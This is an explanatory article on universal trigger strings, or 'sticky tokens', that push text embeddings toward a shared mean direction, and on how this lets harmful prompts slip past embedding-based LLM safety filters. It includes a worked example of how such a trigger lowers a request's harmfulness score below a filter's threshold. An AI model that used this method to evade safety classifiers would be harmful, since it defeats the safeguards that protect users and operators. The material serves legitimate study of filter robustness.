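# Universal trigger strings against safety filters built on text embeddings

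## What is an embedding filter, and what is a universal trigger?

An embedding filter is a safeguard that converts a text into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, and uses those numbers to decide whether to block the text. Developers use these filters with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to stop requests for harmful material and attempts to override a model's instructions. A universal trigger is a fixed string that changes a model's result on most texts it is added to. The two subjects became connected in 2024, when competitors in a data-science contest noticed that an irrelevant word could make the embeddings of unrelated texts more alike. A string that does this to almost any text can also make a filter misclassify texts, because the filter's decision depends only on the embedding.

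### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or special symbols, such as one that marks the end of a text. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. In *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested 40 embedding models with vocabularies of about 30,000 to 250,000 tokens.

An embedding model then computes a single vector for the whole text, often by averaging its vectors for the individual tokens and rescaling the result to length one. Each model's vectors have a fixed number of entries, whatever the length of the text. Some small models use 384, and one that OpenAI sells uses 1,536. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

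The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. When both vectors have length one, the formula reduces to u · v.

Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of hundreds, with these invented values. "How do I reset my password?" gets (0.8, 0.6, 0), "I can't log in to my account" gets (0.6, 0.8, 0), and "Add the onions and stir" gets (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length one. The two account questions have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, while the password question and the recipe have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in real models even unrelated sentences tend to score well above 0 because their embeddings share a direction.

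### Two ways to build the filter

A guardrail is any safeguard outside the language model. It can check the user's prompt before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, argue that evaluations should measure the delay a guardrail adds and the harmless requests it refuses, as well as the share of attacks it blocks.

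One way to build an embedding filter is to train a classifier. The developer collects harmful and harmless texts, labels them, embeds them all, and fits an ordinary statistical classifier to the vectors. For a new text the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Logistic regression is the simplest case. It multiplies each entry of the embedding x by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

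p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The score therefore depends only on how far the embedding lies along the direction of the weight vector w. Other classifiers have more complicated boundaries in the same space.

The alternative is to skip the training and compare each new text with stored examples. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) built such a filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its safety training rules out. They stored the embeddings of known jailbreaks and known harmless prompts. For each new prompt, the filter finds the nearest stored examples by cosine similarity, scores jailbreaks as positive and harmless prompts as negative, and classifies the prompt by the average score. Vigil, an open-source safety tool for language models, also uses such a database.

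Embedding filters are attractive largely because they are fast. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) measured about 35 milliseconds to embed a prompt on a modest graphics processor, plus 2.3 milliseconds for its fastest classifier. It gives a figure of 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to judge whether content is safe. The *Reflex-Guard* embedding model has 33 million parameters, while a typical language model has billions, so developers can run it on their own machines without sending users' prompts to another company.

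Retraining also takes little compute. When new attacks appear, the developer can refit the small classifier or add a few stored examples without changing the embedding model. Galinkin and Sablotny make this argument for their own design, though they didn't measure the compute or delay involved. The design is limited because the classifier receives only the embedding, not the words, so two texts with the same embedding get the same verdict regardless of their content.

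### AUC and the decision threshold

Researchers often grade a filter by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a filter with a perfect AUC can still miss harmful texts if its blocking threshold is too high. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.90, 0.22 and 0.18, and three harmless ones score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The AUC is 1 because every harmful text outranks every harmless one, but a threshold of 0.25 lets two of the three harmful texts through. A threshold of 0.15 would block all three without blocking any harmless text. Real scores overlap, however, so lowering the threshold also means refusing more harmless requests.

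Ahmed and colleagues tested seven classifiers, one of which compares a prompt with its five nearest stored examples. That classifier had an AUC of 0.969 but still missed 14% of the harmful prompts at their threshold of 0.25. An attacker only has to move one text from just above the threshold to just below it, not disrupt the overall ranking.

### Three published filters

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) trained classifiers on text embeddings to detect prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a model's input to override those of the developer. They gathered 467,057 distinct prompts from public datasets, 23.5% of them malicious, and used four fifths for training and the rest for testing. Of the three embedding models and three classifiers they tried, the best pairing was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with a random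 forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, which had an AUC of 0.764.

The paper also reports a precision of 0.867 (normally the share of blocked prompts that were malicious) and a recall of 0.870 (normally the share of malicious prompts that the filter caught). Both look much better than the AUC, but they probably don't have their usual meanings here. The published numbers fit together almost exactly if precision and recall are averages of the values for malicious and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each, and if the AUC was computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. The paper doesn't state this, but if it is right, the filter caught only about 56% of the malicious prompts and let about 96% of the harmless ones pass.

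Galinkin and Sablotny, whose paper first appeared in December 2024, used a smaller collection of 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. They tried four embedding models with several kinds of classifier. A random forest on embeddings from a model by the data company Snowflake did best on their own test set, with an F1 of 0.833 (F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1). It missed 21.9% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts. The best filter built on stored examples used a different embedding model and had a lower F1 of 0.793. It missed fewer jailbreaks, about 12%, but wrongly flagged more harmless prompts, about 3%. Which is better depends on how serious a missed attack would be for the developer.

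Results on data from outside Galinkin and Sablotny's own collection varied widely. On ToxicChat, a public dataset that mixes some jailbreaks with many other unpleasant prompts, the Snowflake filter missed 81% of the jailbreaks. Its false-alarm rate was 0.24%, which suggests that the threshold was far too high for this dataset. They give no AUC, however, so we can't tell whether the missed jailbreaks scored just below the threshold or as low as typical harmless prompts. On JailbreakHub, which they consider their most realistic test, F1 reached 0.960. That score is less impressive than it looks, because JailbreakHub comes from the same research group's collection that supplied most of the training prompts.

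Both sets of scores are now dated. Galinkin and Sablotny's comparison with a general-purpose language model, for instance, used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The design is still in use, and Ahmed and colleagues published their version in August 2026. It pairs BGE-small, a compact embedding model that represents each text as 384 numbers, with gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used 30,568 prompts, about half of them harmful, and kept 4,568 for testing. At a threshold of 0.25, the filter caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts, and its AUC was 0.990.

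That is a far better score than 0.764, but the two came from different prompts and probably from different ways of computing AUC. The score of 0.990 may also not hold in ordinary use. Every harmless prompt in the study came from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chatbots, so the classifier may have learned in part to recognise AlpacaEval. Two of the paper's other figures can't both be true of the same test. A precision of 95.2% means that about one in twenty blocked prompts was harmless, yet a later passage puts the highest score of any harmless test prompt at 0.027, far below the threshold. The headline delay of 37.6 milliseconds belongs to a different classifier from the one that caught 95.9%, which needed about 45 milliseconds, though that is still quick. These problems don't make the filter a bad one, but they make its ordinary test scores an unreliable baseline, even before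 anyone tries to fool it with an unfamiliar attack. Some unfamiliar attacks got past it entirely at the default threshold.

### One string for every text

In most attacks on text classifiers, the attacker alters one text until the model gets it wrong, then starts again with the next. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead searched for a single short string that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong answer on any text from a dataset. They judged each candidate string by its average effect over many texts, to avoid selecting one that worked only on a few unusual sentences.

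One of Wallace and colleagues' targets was the Stanford Natural Language Inference test. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model must classify whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). When they added a single word to the start of the second sentence, three models' average accuracy on the entailment items fell from 89.94% to 0.55%.

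Guessing at random among three answers would have scored about 33%. A result near zero means that the word consistently led the models to a wrong answer, and with one such word a model labelled more than 99% of the entailment items as contradictions. This happened partly because certain words appear so often in one kind of item in the training data that a model can rely on them and neglect the sentences. The effect was much smaller on contradiction items, where the added words lowered accuracy by between 8 and 20 percentage points on average.

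A universal string is a bigger problem than one made for a single input because it only has to be found once. After that, anyone can use it and pass it on without access to the model or technical skill. The choice of model used to find the string may not matter much either. Wallace and colleagues used two of their three models in the search, and on the entailment items the third model lost the most accuracy.

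These classifiers were each trained for one task, and the triggers exploited quirks of that task. An embedding filter is built on a general-purpose model that many developers may share. A string that moves the embedding itself would threaten every filter built on that model, whatever data each developer used to train the classifier on top.

### The word that raised contest scores

The first public sign of such a string came from LLM Prompt Recovery, a prize contest that the data-science platform Kaggle ran in 2024. Competitors received a text and a version rewritten by Gemma, a Google language model, and had to guess the prompt behind the rewriting. One competitor's notes, *Business Understanding*, describe the scoring. For each of about 1,300 hidden items, Kaggle embedded the guess and the true prompt with a model called sentence-t5-base, took the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,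 and cubed it. Cubing was meant to reduce the high scores that wrong answers get from embedding similarity. A similarity of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.73, while 0.6 becomes only 0.22.

Competitors soon found that they could raise their scores without guessing any better. The same competitor reports in *Iteration 07 pause and analysis* that adding one bland sentence to every guess raised the score from 0.61 to 0.63. The competitor estimated the leaderboard's uncertainty at about 0.02, so a single gain of that size would mean little, but the improvement was consistent. A team in the top 3.4% describes the same trick in *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* and admits it was meant to game the metric.

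Adding certain irrelevant tokens to a sentence, including one particular word and one of the model's special symbols, made it look more similar to sentences on other subjects. Chen and colleagues credit this discovery to a discussion on the contest's forum. It is stranger than the effect of a bland sentence about rewriting text, which is at least related to the prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested the claim on sentence-t5-base with pairs drawn from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. They added the odd word repeatedly to one sentence of each pair, then did the same with an ordinary English word for comparison. The odd word moved the similarities towards about 0.8, wherever they had started, while the ordinary word changed them far less. The average similarity between entries in the model's own vocabulary is also about 0.8. The competitors had noticed only that similarities rise, which tends to happen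 to pairs that start below 0.8 and helps a contestant with a poor guess. Pairs that start above 0.8 can lose similarity. Under the contest's rule, a guess unrelated to the true prompt would score about 0.51 once the word had raised its similarity to 0.8.

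## Why do embeddings of unrelated texts point the same way?

In many embedding models, the vectors of all texts share a large component. Averaging the vectors reveals it, because the differences between texts tend to cancel out.

### The mean vector and its length

The mean vector, μ, is the entry-by-entry average of the embeddings of a large, varied collection of texts. Its length, ‖μ‖, is the mean norm, and μ divided by that length is the mean direction. The mean norm would be close to 0 if the embeddings pointed in all directions equally, because they would cancel, and 1 if they were all identical. Researchers call an even spread isotropy and an uneven one anisotropy.

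The mean norm also fixes how similar two random texts are on average. Draw two texts s and t independently from the collection, and call their embeddings e(s) and e(t). Both have length one, so their cosine similarity is just e(s) · e(t). Because the draws are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

average of e(s) · e(t) = μ · μ = ‖μ‖²

The average similarity of two random texts equals the square of the mean embedding's norm. If that norm is 0.6, random pairs have an average similarity of 0.36.

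The three invented embeddings from the previous section, (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), have a mean vector of about (0.47, 0.67, 0.27), whose norm is about 0.86. The average similarity over all nine ways of drawing two of them is about 0.73, which is the square of that norm. Three of the nine draws pick the same text twice and so have a similarity of 1, and without them the average is 0.60. In a collection of 1,000 texts, repeats are so rare that they change the average by less than 0.001.

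A text's similarity to the mean direction averages ‖μ‖, which is higher than the average similarity between two texts, ‖μ‖². In the model with a mean norm of 0.6, texts have an average similarity of 0.6 to the mean direction but only 0.36 to each other. On a globe with the mean direction at the north pole, the texts would lie in a band around the pole, at roughly the same latitude but far apart in longitude.

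### Measurements on real models

The identity can be tested on four models with data from two papers. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the average similarity of unrelated Wikipedia texts. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2026) reports mean norms measured on 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the teams weren't independent, but the text samples were different.

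| Embedding model | Average similarity of two texts | Mean norm this implies | Mean norm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The implied and measured values agree to within about 0.01. This also clears up a slip in one of Liang and colleagues' formulas, which treats the average similarity between texts as equal to the average similarity to the mean direction, and so omits a factor of ‖μ‖. If their 0.71 for sentence-t5-base were a similarity to the mean direction, the mean norm would be 0.71, not 0.84. The slip doesn't change which triggers rank highest, because the missing factor is the same for every candidate.

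The figure of 0.71 is for whole texts, while the average of about 0.8 that Chen and colleagues found is between entries in the same model's vocabulary.

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing the model's mean norm. In sentence-t5-base, unrelated texts have an average similarity of 0.71, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, while a Wikipedia text and its simplified rewording average 0.96. Almost all the variation in similarity that reflects meaning falls between those two numbers. In nomic-embed-text-v1, the corresponding averages are 0.36 and 0.90. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore typical of unrelated texts in sentence-t5-base but well above that level in nomic-embed-text-v1, so a developer who switches embedding models can't keep the old similarity threshold.

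Ren and colleagues measured 38 models, whose mean norms range from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small and a small Russian model. By the identity, the average similarity between unrelated texts is about 0.04 for the first model and 0.74 for the other two. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which they studied most closely, has a mean norm of 0.85. The five models from Snowflake, whose technology Galinkin and Sablotny used in their best filter, range from 0.62 to 0.80.

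Of the 38 models, 34 have a mean norm of at least 0.5, but we can't infer from this how common large values are in general, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added models above 0.5 after noticing that these responded best to their correction. Still, large mean norms occur in widely used models from many developers, and at least one popular model has almost none of the effect.

### Does the direction belong to the model or to the texts?

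A mean vector might only reflect the texts that were averaged. English encyclopaedia sentences have a lot in common, and their average could simply represent their shared language and genre. The mean direction would then change with the collection and be unreliable for other kinds of text.

Ren and colleagues tested this on multilingual-e5-large-instruct by averaging the embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences from each of ten languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. The norm of the mean embedding barely changed, from 0.849 for English alone to 0.843 for all ten languages. Its direction turned by only 13°, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

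The test slightly overstates how close the directions are, because English makes up a tenth of the pooled average. If the other nine languages have about the same mean norm as English, their mean directions work out to be roughly 16° from the English one. That is still close enough that most of the mean vector in this model can't come from the English language.

Changing the instruction in front of the text had a more mixed effect. Some embedding models expect a short instruction that describes the task, and Ren and colleagues recomputed the mean with two such instructions. The search instruction turned the mean direction by 8°, but the classification instruction turned it by 30° and raised the mean norm from 0.849 to 0.926. They describe the mean as nearly unchanged across prompts, which is fair for the search instruction but understates the effect of the classification one. The higher norm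 also implies that the average similarity of two random texts rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Starting every text with the same words was therefore enough to make the embeddings of unrelated texts noticeably more similar, even though nobody had chosen the words for that purpose.

All of these results come from one model and from Wikipedia text. Neither paper compares the mean direction of encyclopaedia sentences with that of, for example, chat messages or computer code. The evidence suggests that the mean direction depends mostly on the model and somewhat on the input text.

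### How many texts does it take to find?

Estimating the direction takes very little data. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 texts and report that anything above 100 gives a sufficiently accurate estimate. The reason is that the error shrinks quickly when the embeddings have a lot in common. For an average over N independent texts, the expected squared error is

(1 − ‖μ‖²) / N

With 100 texts and a mean norm of 0.84, the typical error has a length of about 0.05, which tilts the estimated direction by less than 4°. The tilt is about 8° for a mean norm of 0.60, and would be about 27° for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose mean norm is 0.19. So 100 texts are enough only for models with a strong shared direction, like those Liang and colleagues tested. Anyone who can embed a hundred ordinary texts with such a model can find its mean direction without seeing its internals.

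### Why the principal singular vector is almost the same

Another standard way to look for a dominant direction in a set of embeddings is to compute the principal singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. This is the unit vector v that maximizes the average of (e · v)² over all embeddings e. Liang and colleagues computed it for five models, and in every case it was within half a degree of the mean direction.

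To see why, split each embedding into the mean vector and a remainder, e = μ + r. The remainders average to zero, so

average of (e · v)² = (μ · v)² + average of (r · v)²

The first term measures how well v lines up with the mean vector. It reaches its maximum, ‖μ‖², when v is the mean direction. The other term measures how much texts differ from one another along v. Each embedding has length 1, so ‖μ‖² and the remainders' variation, summed over all directions, add up to 1. In sentence-t5-base the mean accounts for 0.71 of that total, which leaves 0.29 spread over hundreds of other directions. Each of those accounts for much less than the mean does, so the best v is almost exactly the mean direction.

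The argument is weaker when the mean is small. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, ‖μ‖² is only about one and a half times the remainders' variation along the direction in which they vary most. Ren and colleagues found an angle of about 13° between this model's mean direction and its principal singular vector. The angle was about 1° or less in four models with larger means that they also examined.

The two methods agree because the mean is large, so their agreement adds no separate evidence about where the direction comes from. Liang and colleagues reproduced this agreement with random vectors unrelated to language. They added one fixed vector to all of them, rescaled each to length one, and compared the mean with the principal singular vector as they increased the fixed vector's length.

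Ren and colleagues found that, once the mean is subtracted, the direction in which embeddings vary most is mostly different from the mean direction that texts share. The two are nearly perpendicular in three of the five models, with cosines below 0.1, and the cosines range from 0.03 to 0.51 across all five.

### Rare words, self-attention or neither?

Researchers noticed the uneven spread of embeddings in language models well before anyone connected it with safety filters, and they disagree about its cause. Gao and colleagues (2019) called it the representation degeneration problem and attributed it to the way language models learn rare words.

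A language model predicts the next token by comparing a vector for the preceding text with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each training step moves the correct token's vector towards the text's vector and all the others away from it. A rare token is hardly ever correct, so almost every step pushes its vector away. Because the texts' vectors have a direction in common, these steps push the rare tokens' vectors in a similar direction, and they end up bunched in a narrow cone.

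*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports this account with an experiment. Keeping the rare tokens' vectors fixed during training was enough to reduce the problem across the whole vocabulary. The paper suggests that the rare tokens' vectors degenerate first and the common ones follow.

That explains the vectors a model uses to choose its output. They can also affect how the model processes its input, because many models save memory by using one table of token vectors for both, a practice known as weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that the output side dominates the shared table early in training, and that the table ends up more like the output table of an untied model than its input table. An embedding model built from such a language model could inherit the distortion, though the paper tested only language models.

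Godey and colleagues (2024) think the crowding is inherent to self-attention, the step in which a transformer updates each token's vector using the others. Most current language and embedding models are transformers. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, they report the same crowding in transformers that process characters, speech or images, which have no long list of rare words that could cause it. If they are right, fixing the treatment of rare tokens would reduce the crowding but wouldn't remove it.

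Machina and Mercer (2024) deny that the effect is inherent to transformers. Their main evidence is that the larger models in Pythia, a family of open language models, have fairly evenly spread embeddings. One real exception refutes a claim about all transformers, but not the weaker claim that self-attention tends to produce crowding that training can then undo. The weaker claim seems to me the more plausible reading of both results.

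The cause is still debated. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, again describes the effect as inherent and tracks it across training checkpoints in Pythia and two other model families. Liang and colleagues compare the effect to a physical system that has no preferred direction but settles into one anyway, though they don't test the analogy.

Most of this work concerns the vectors inside language models. Embedding models are trained further to bring texts with similar meanings together, and that training can change the mean norm a great deal. Ren and colleagues measured a mean norm of 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.82 for GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a further-trained version of the same model. The mean norm can also fall, as it did from 0.82 to 0.59 between the first version and version 1.5 of the base-sized English BGE model. Architecture alone can't explain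 such differences between closely related models, and Ren and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Some unevenness is useful

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) argues that spreading embeddings perfectly evenly in all directions, known as strict isotropy, would conflict with what classifiers need. Suppose harmful texts gather in one region and harmless texts in another. Their embeddings then vary more along the line joining the two groups than along other lines, which strict isotropy rules out. Without such clusters, a simple classifier like logistic regression has a much harder time drawing a boundary.

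Their argument concerns unequal variation between texts, not the mean vector, which all texts share. That vector doesn't help to tell a harmful text from a harmless one, so a developer could in principle subtract it and keep the clusters. Removing all the unevenness is riskier, and it lowered the benchmark scores of all five models that Ren and colleagues tried it on.

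## How can one short string shift almost any text?

All of a model's embeddings share a component that doesn't depend on what the text is about. A string that enlarges this component can therefore have much the same effect on the embedding of a recipe as on that of a request for help with a crime.

### Positive and negative triggers

Write m for the mean direction, so that μ = ‖μ‖m. Any embedding e of length one is the sum of a part along m and a part perpendicular to it:

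e = a·m + b·r, with a² + b² = 1

The number a is the text's similarity to the mean direction. The unit vector r holds everything that sets the text apart from others, including its subject, its tone and whether it is harmful. If the mean direction is the north pole of the globe from the previous section, a determines the text's latitude and r determines its longitude.

A positive trigger raises a, which moves the text towards the pole. This makes the text more similar to other texts on average, because its average similarity to a random text is e · μ = a‖μ‖. As a rises, b must shrink, because a² + b² = 1. At the pole, b is 0 and the embedding holds no information about the text's subject. Finding a positive trigger means searching for the string that gives the highest similarity to the mean direction, averaged over many texts.

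A negative trigger moves a text away from texts with the same meaning, but not towards any fixed point. It can move the text around the globe at the same latitude or down towards the equator. Liang and colleagues measured the average similarity between Wikipedia texts and their simplified rewordings. In sentence-t5-base, the strongest single token they found lowered it from 0.96 to 0.89, which widens the angle between the two texts from about 16° to 27°. In nomic-embed-text-v1, the similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.76. It fell most, from 0.97 to 0.34, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that they turned into an embedding model by averaging its token vectors.

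A positive trigger can make a text more similar to unrelated texts while barely reducing its similarity to its own rewording. Suppose the strongest positive trigger for sentence-t5-base moves a text straight towards the pole. By the formula above, the text's similarity to its rewording drops from 0.96 to about 0.95, while its average similarity to unrelated texts rises from 0.71 to 0.79.

Liang and colleagues also looked for strings that push a text away from all other texts, towards the south pole. Several of the strongest were ordinary English negation words. In sentence-t5-base, these strings lowered the average similarity between texts from 0.71 to 0.67, but they didn't weaken the filters at all. This is probably because b grows from 0.54 to about 0.61 when a falls from 0.84 to about 0.80, so whatever made a harmful text look harmful becomes slightly larger.

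### How far the known triggers move a text

Because a is at most 1, no positive trigger can raise the average similarity, a‖μ‖, above the mean norm, ‖μ‖. The table compares this limit with the strongest single-token triggers that Liang and colleagues found. The last two columns are calculated from their averages, with the mean norm taken as the square root of the figure for ordinary text.

| Model | Average similarity to other texts | With the strongest positive trigger | Ceiling | Share of the possible rise |
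|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | about 60% |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 | about 66% |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 | about 38% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | about 33% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 | about 14% |

The percentages are rough because the published averages have only two decimal places. Still, the strongest trigger achieves more than half of the possible rise in sentence-t5-base and about a seventh in e5-base-v2, although the two models have almost the same mean norm. A large mean norm makes a strong positive trigger possible, but the vocabulary may not contain one. The best multi-token positive triggers that Liang and colleagues list for sentence-t5-base reached 0.75, less than the best single token, but their search for longer strings used an approximation and may have missed better ones.

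The ceiling is very low in a model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose mean norm is 0.19, so no string can make its texts look alike on average. The low ceiling doesn't make the model safe, because a string could still move a text to the pole and erase its meaning, leaving it with a low similarity to everything.

### An example with two axes

Suppose embeddings had only two entries. The first is the text's similarity to the mean direction, and the second measures its harmfulness. The filter blocks any text whose second entry is at least 0.40, so it blocks a harmful text at (0.84, 0.54). The value 0.84 is the average for ordinary text in sentence-t5-base, and 0.54 gives the embedding a length of one.

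Now the attacker adds a positive trigger as strong as the best one for that model. Dividing the measured average similarity of 0.79 by the mean norm of 0.84 gives a new first entry of 0.94. The text moves to (0.94, 0.35), rounded from slightly more exact values, and the filter lets it through. The request still contains every harmful word. Its harmfulness entry fell by about a third only because the first entry grew and the total length had to stay at one.

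In a real embedding, the remainder is spread over hundreds of directions, and harmfulness accounts for only part of it. A text that moves straight towards the pole still keeps about 65% of every other component. If the filter's threshold applies to one of these components, a harmful text passes the filter unless its original score was more than about one and a half times the threshold.

Shrinking alone is a limited attack. The same trigger moves a harmless text from (0.84, −0.54) to (0.94, −0.35), so the harmful text still ranks above it. If every text carried the trigger, the ranking and the AUC wouldn't change. An attacker adds the trigger only to harmful texts, but even then shrinking can move a harmful text no further than 0 on the second axis, where it looks neutral rather than harmless.

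The filter's use of the first axis can make matters worse. Nearly all the developer's training texts have a first entry near 0.84, so training hardly determines how the classifier treats other values. For example, a filter that blocks a text when its two entries add up to at least 1.24 gives the same verdicts as the original filter when the first entry is 0.84, and it still blocks the altered text, whose entries add up to 1.29. A filter that blocks a text when the second entry minus the first is at least −0.44 also gives the same verdicts at 0.84, but it lets the altered text through by a wide margin, because the difference is −0.59. Training texts at 0.84 give the developer no reason to prefer either filter. Liang and colleagues give a similar but more general explanation, that positive triggers take texts outside the band where the filter had training data.

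A negative trigger gets past the same filter without moving the text nearer to the pole. Suppose the example has a third axis for a topic such as cookery, and the harmful text starts at (0.84, 0.54, 0). A negative trigger could move it to (0.84, 0.34, 0.42), where the filter lets it through. The text's similarity to its original embedding is then 0.89.

### A proof and its limits

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that strong positive triggers move texts close to the mean direction. They assume that there is a string w that makes any text carrying it similar to every other text:

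e(s + w) · e(t) ≥ cos θ for all texts s and t

where cos θ is close to 1. From this they derive

e(s + w) · m ≥ √(1 − tan²θ) for every text s

To prove this, let x be the embedding of any text s with the string added. By assumption, the embedding of every text t lies within an angle θ of x, so its part perpendicular to x has a length of at most sin θ. An average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, so the part of μ perpendicular to x also has a length of at most sin θ. The part of μ along x is an average of numbers that are all at least cos θ, so μ has a length of at least cos θ. The sine of the angle between x and μ is the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of μ, which is at most sin θ / cos θ = tan θ. The cosine of that angle is therefore at least √(1 − tan²θ).

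The proof is correct, but it makes the strong assumption that the string exists. Since t can be any text, all ordinary texts must lie within θ of x, and so within 2θ of one another. If cos θ were 0.95, any two texts would have a similarity of at least 0.80. The average similarity between texts in sentence-t5-base is only 0.71, so that model can't have such a string.

A smaller cos θ makes the assumption easier to meet but weakens the bound, which reaches 0 when cos θ is about 0.71 (where tan θ is 1) and gives no information below that. If we replace the required minimum with the measured average for sentence-t5-base, 0.79, the bound is 0.63, far below the 0.84 average similarity of ordinary text to the mean direction. The true minimum over all pairs can only be lower than the average, so the real guarantee is even weaker.

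The proposition can't guarantee, for any model, that a text with a trigger is closer to the mean direction than the average text without one. The proof shows that cos θ can't exceed the mean norm, ‖μ‖. Setting cos θ = ‖μ‖ in the formula gives the largest possible guarantee, √(2 − 1/‖μ‖²), which never exceeds ‖μ‖, the average similarity of ordinary texts to the mean direction. This maximum is 0.77 for sentence-t5-base. For nomic-embed-text-v1, which has a mean norm of 0.60, the proposition guarantees nothing.

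A simpler argument works better and needs only one step of the same proof. The average similarity of x to all texts is x · μ, which equals ‖μ‖ times the similarity of x to m. Dividing the measured average of 0.79 by ‖μ‖, which is 0.84, gives a similarity to m of 0.94, with no assumption about the least similar pair. Liang and colleagues are therefore right that strong positive triggers move texts towards the mean direction, but only measurement can show whether a given model has such triggers.

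### Sticky tokens

Chen and colleagues made the widest search for strings of this kind, though they defined them by a different effect. Let u be the average similarity between the entries in a model's vocabulary, each embedded as if it were a whole text. A token is sticky if inserting it into one sentence of a pair brings the pair's similarity close to u:

|similarity of s₁ to s₂ with the token inserted − u| ≤ ε

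This must hold for all pairs of sentences s₁ and s₂, and for tokens inserted at the start, the end or random positions. Each model has its own tolerance ε. A sticky token must bring every pair to nearly the same similarity, while a positive trigger only has to raise similarity on average.

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so Chen and colleagues kept only pairs whose similarity started below u and discarded tokens that the tokenizer couldn't decode or reproduce from ordinary text. They then ranked the remaining tokens by how consistently each raised similarity in a small sample, and checked the best candidates against the definition on many more pairs. The sentences came from ten standard English test sets. On sentence-t5-base, the results from their chosen settings agreed with those from their most thorough and compute-intensive run 92% of the time.

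The search found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models. SFR-Embedding-2_R had the fewest, with 2, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct had the most, with 103. The paper's text gives their largest share of any model's vocabulary as 1%, but its own counts give a maximum of about 0.14%. The number of sticky tokens didn't depend consistently on model size. Among the eleven models based on T5, an older Google language model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13, indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

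The totals don't reliably show which models are most exposed. The tolerance varies about eightfold between models, so a token with the same effect in two models can count as sticky in one but not the other. The filtering also removed 6,823 of the 30,522 tokens in a vocabulary that many of the models share, and any sticky tokens among them weren't counted. Because Chen and colleagues tested only pairs that started below u, they didn't check the other half of the definition, which requires similar pairs to come down to u. The earlier experiment on sentence-t5-base suggests that they do, but it covered only one model.

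About 7% of the sticky tokens (64) are special tokens, such as those that mark the start or end of a text. Another 22% (191) contain characters outside the standard English alphabet, including fragments of Russian, Chinese and Arabic words and some mathematical symbols. Many of the rest are ordinary English words, and others are punctuation or word fragments. Related models often share sticky tokens. The end marker is sticky in all eleven T5-based models, and eight of them also share a sticky placeholder, a reserved vocabulary entry that Chen and colleagues classify as unused.

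### Why similarities settle near 0.8

The geometry of positive triggers explains why a token should pull similarities towards a fixed value. If a string moved a text all the way to the mean direction, the text's similarity to any other text would equal that other text's value of a. These values average ‖μ‖, which is 0.84 in sentence-t5-base, and Liang and colleagues found that they cluster tightly around their average. Similarities would therefore rise or fall to about 0.84, depending on where they started. Chen and colleagues saw them settle at about 0.8 in that model, slightly below the value expected if the text moved all the way to the mean direction.

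Comparing the mean norms that Ren and colleagues measured with the values of u that Chen and colleagues report would test the same prediction for other models. A sticky token keeps similarities near u, so u should be close to the mean norm if sticky tokens move texts to the mean direction.

| Model | Average similarity of two texts | Mean norm | u |
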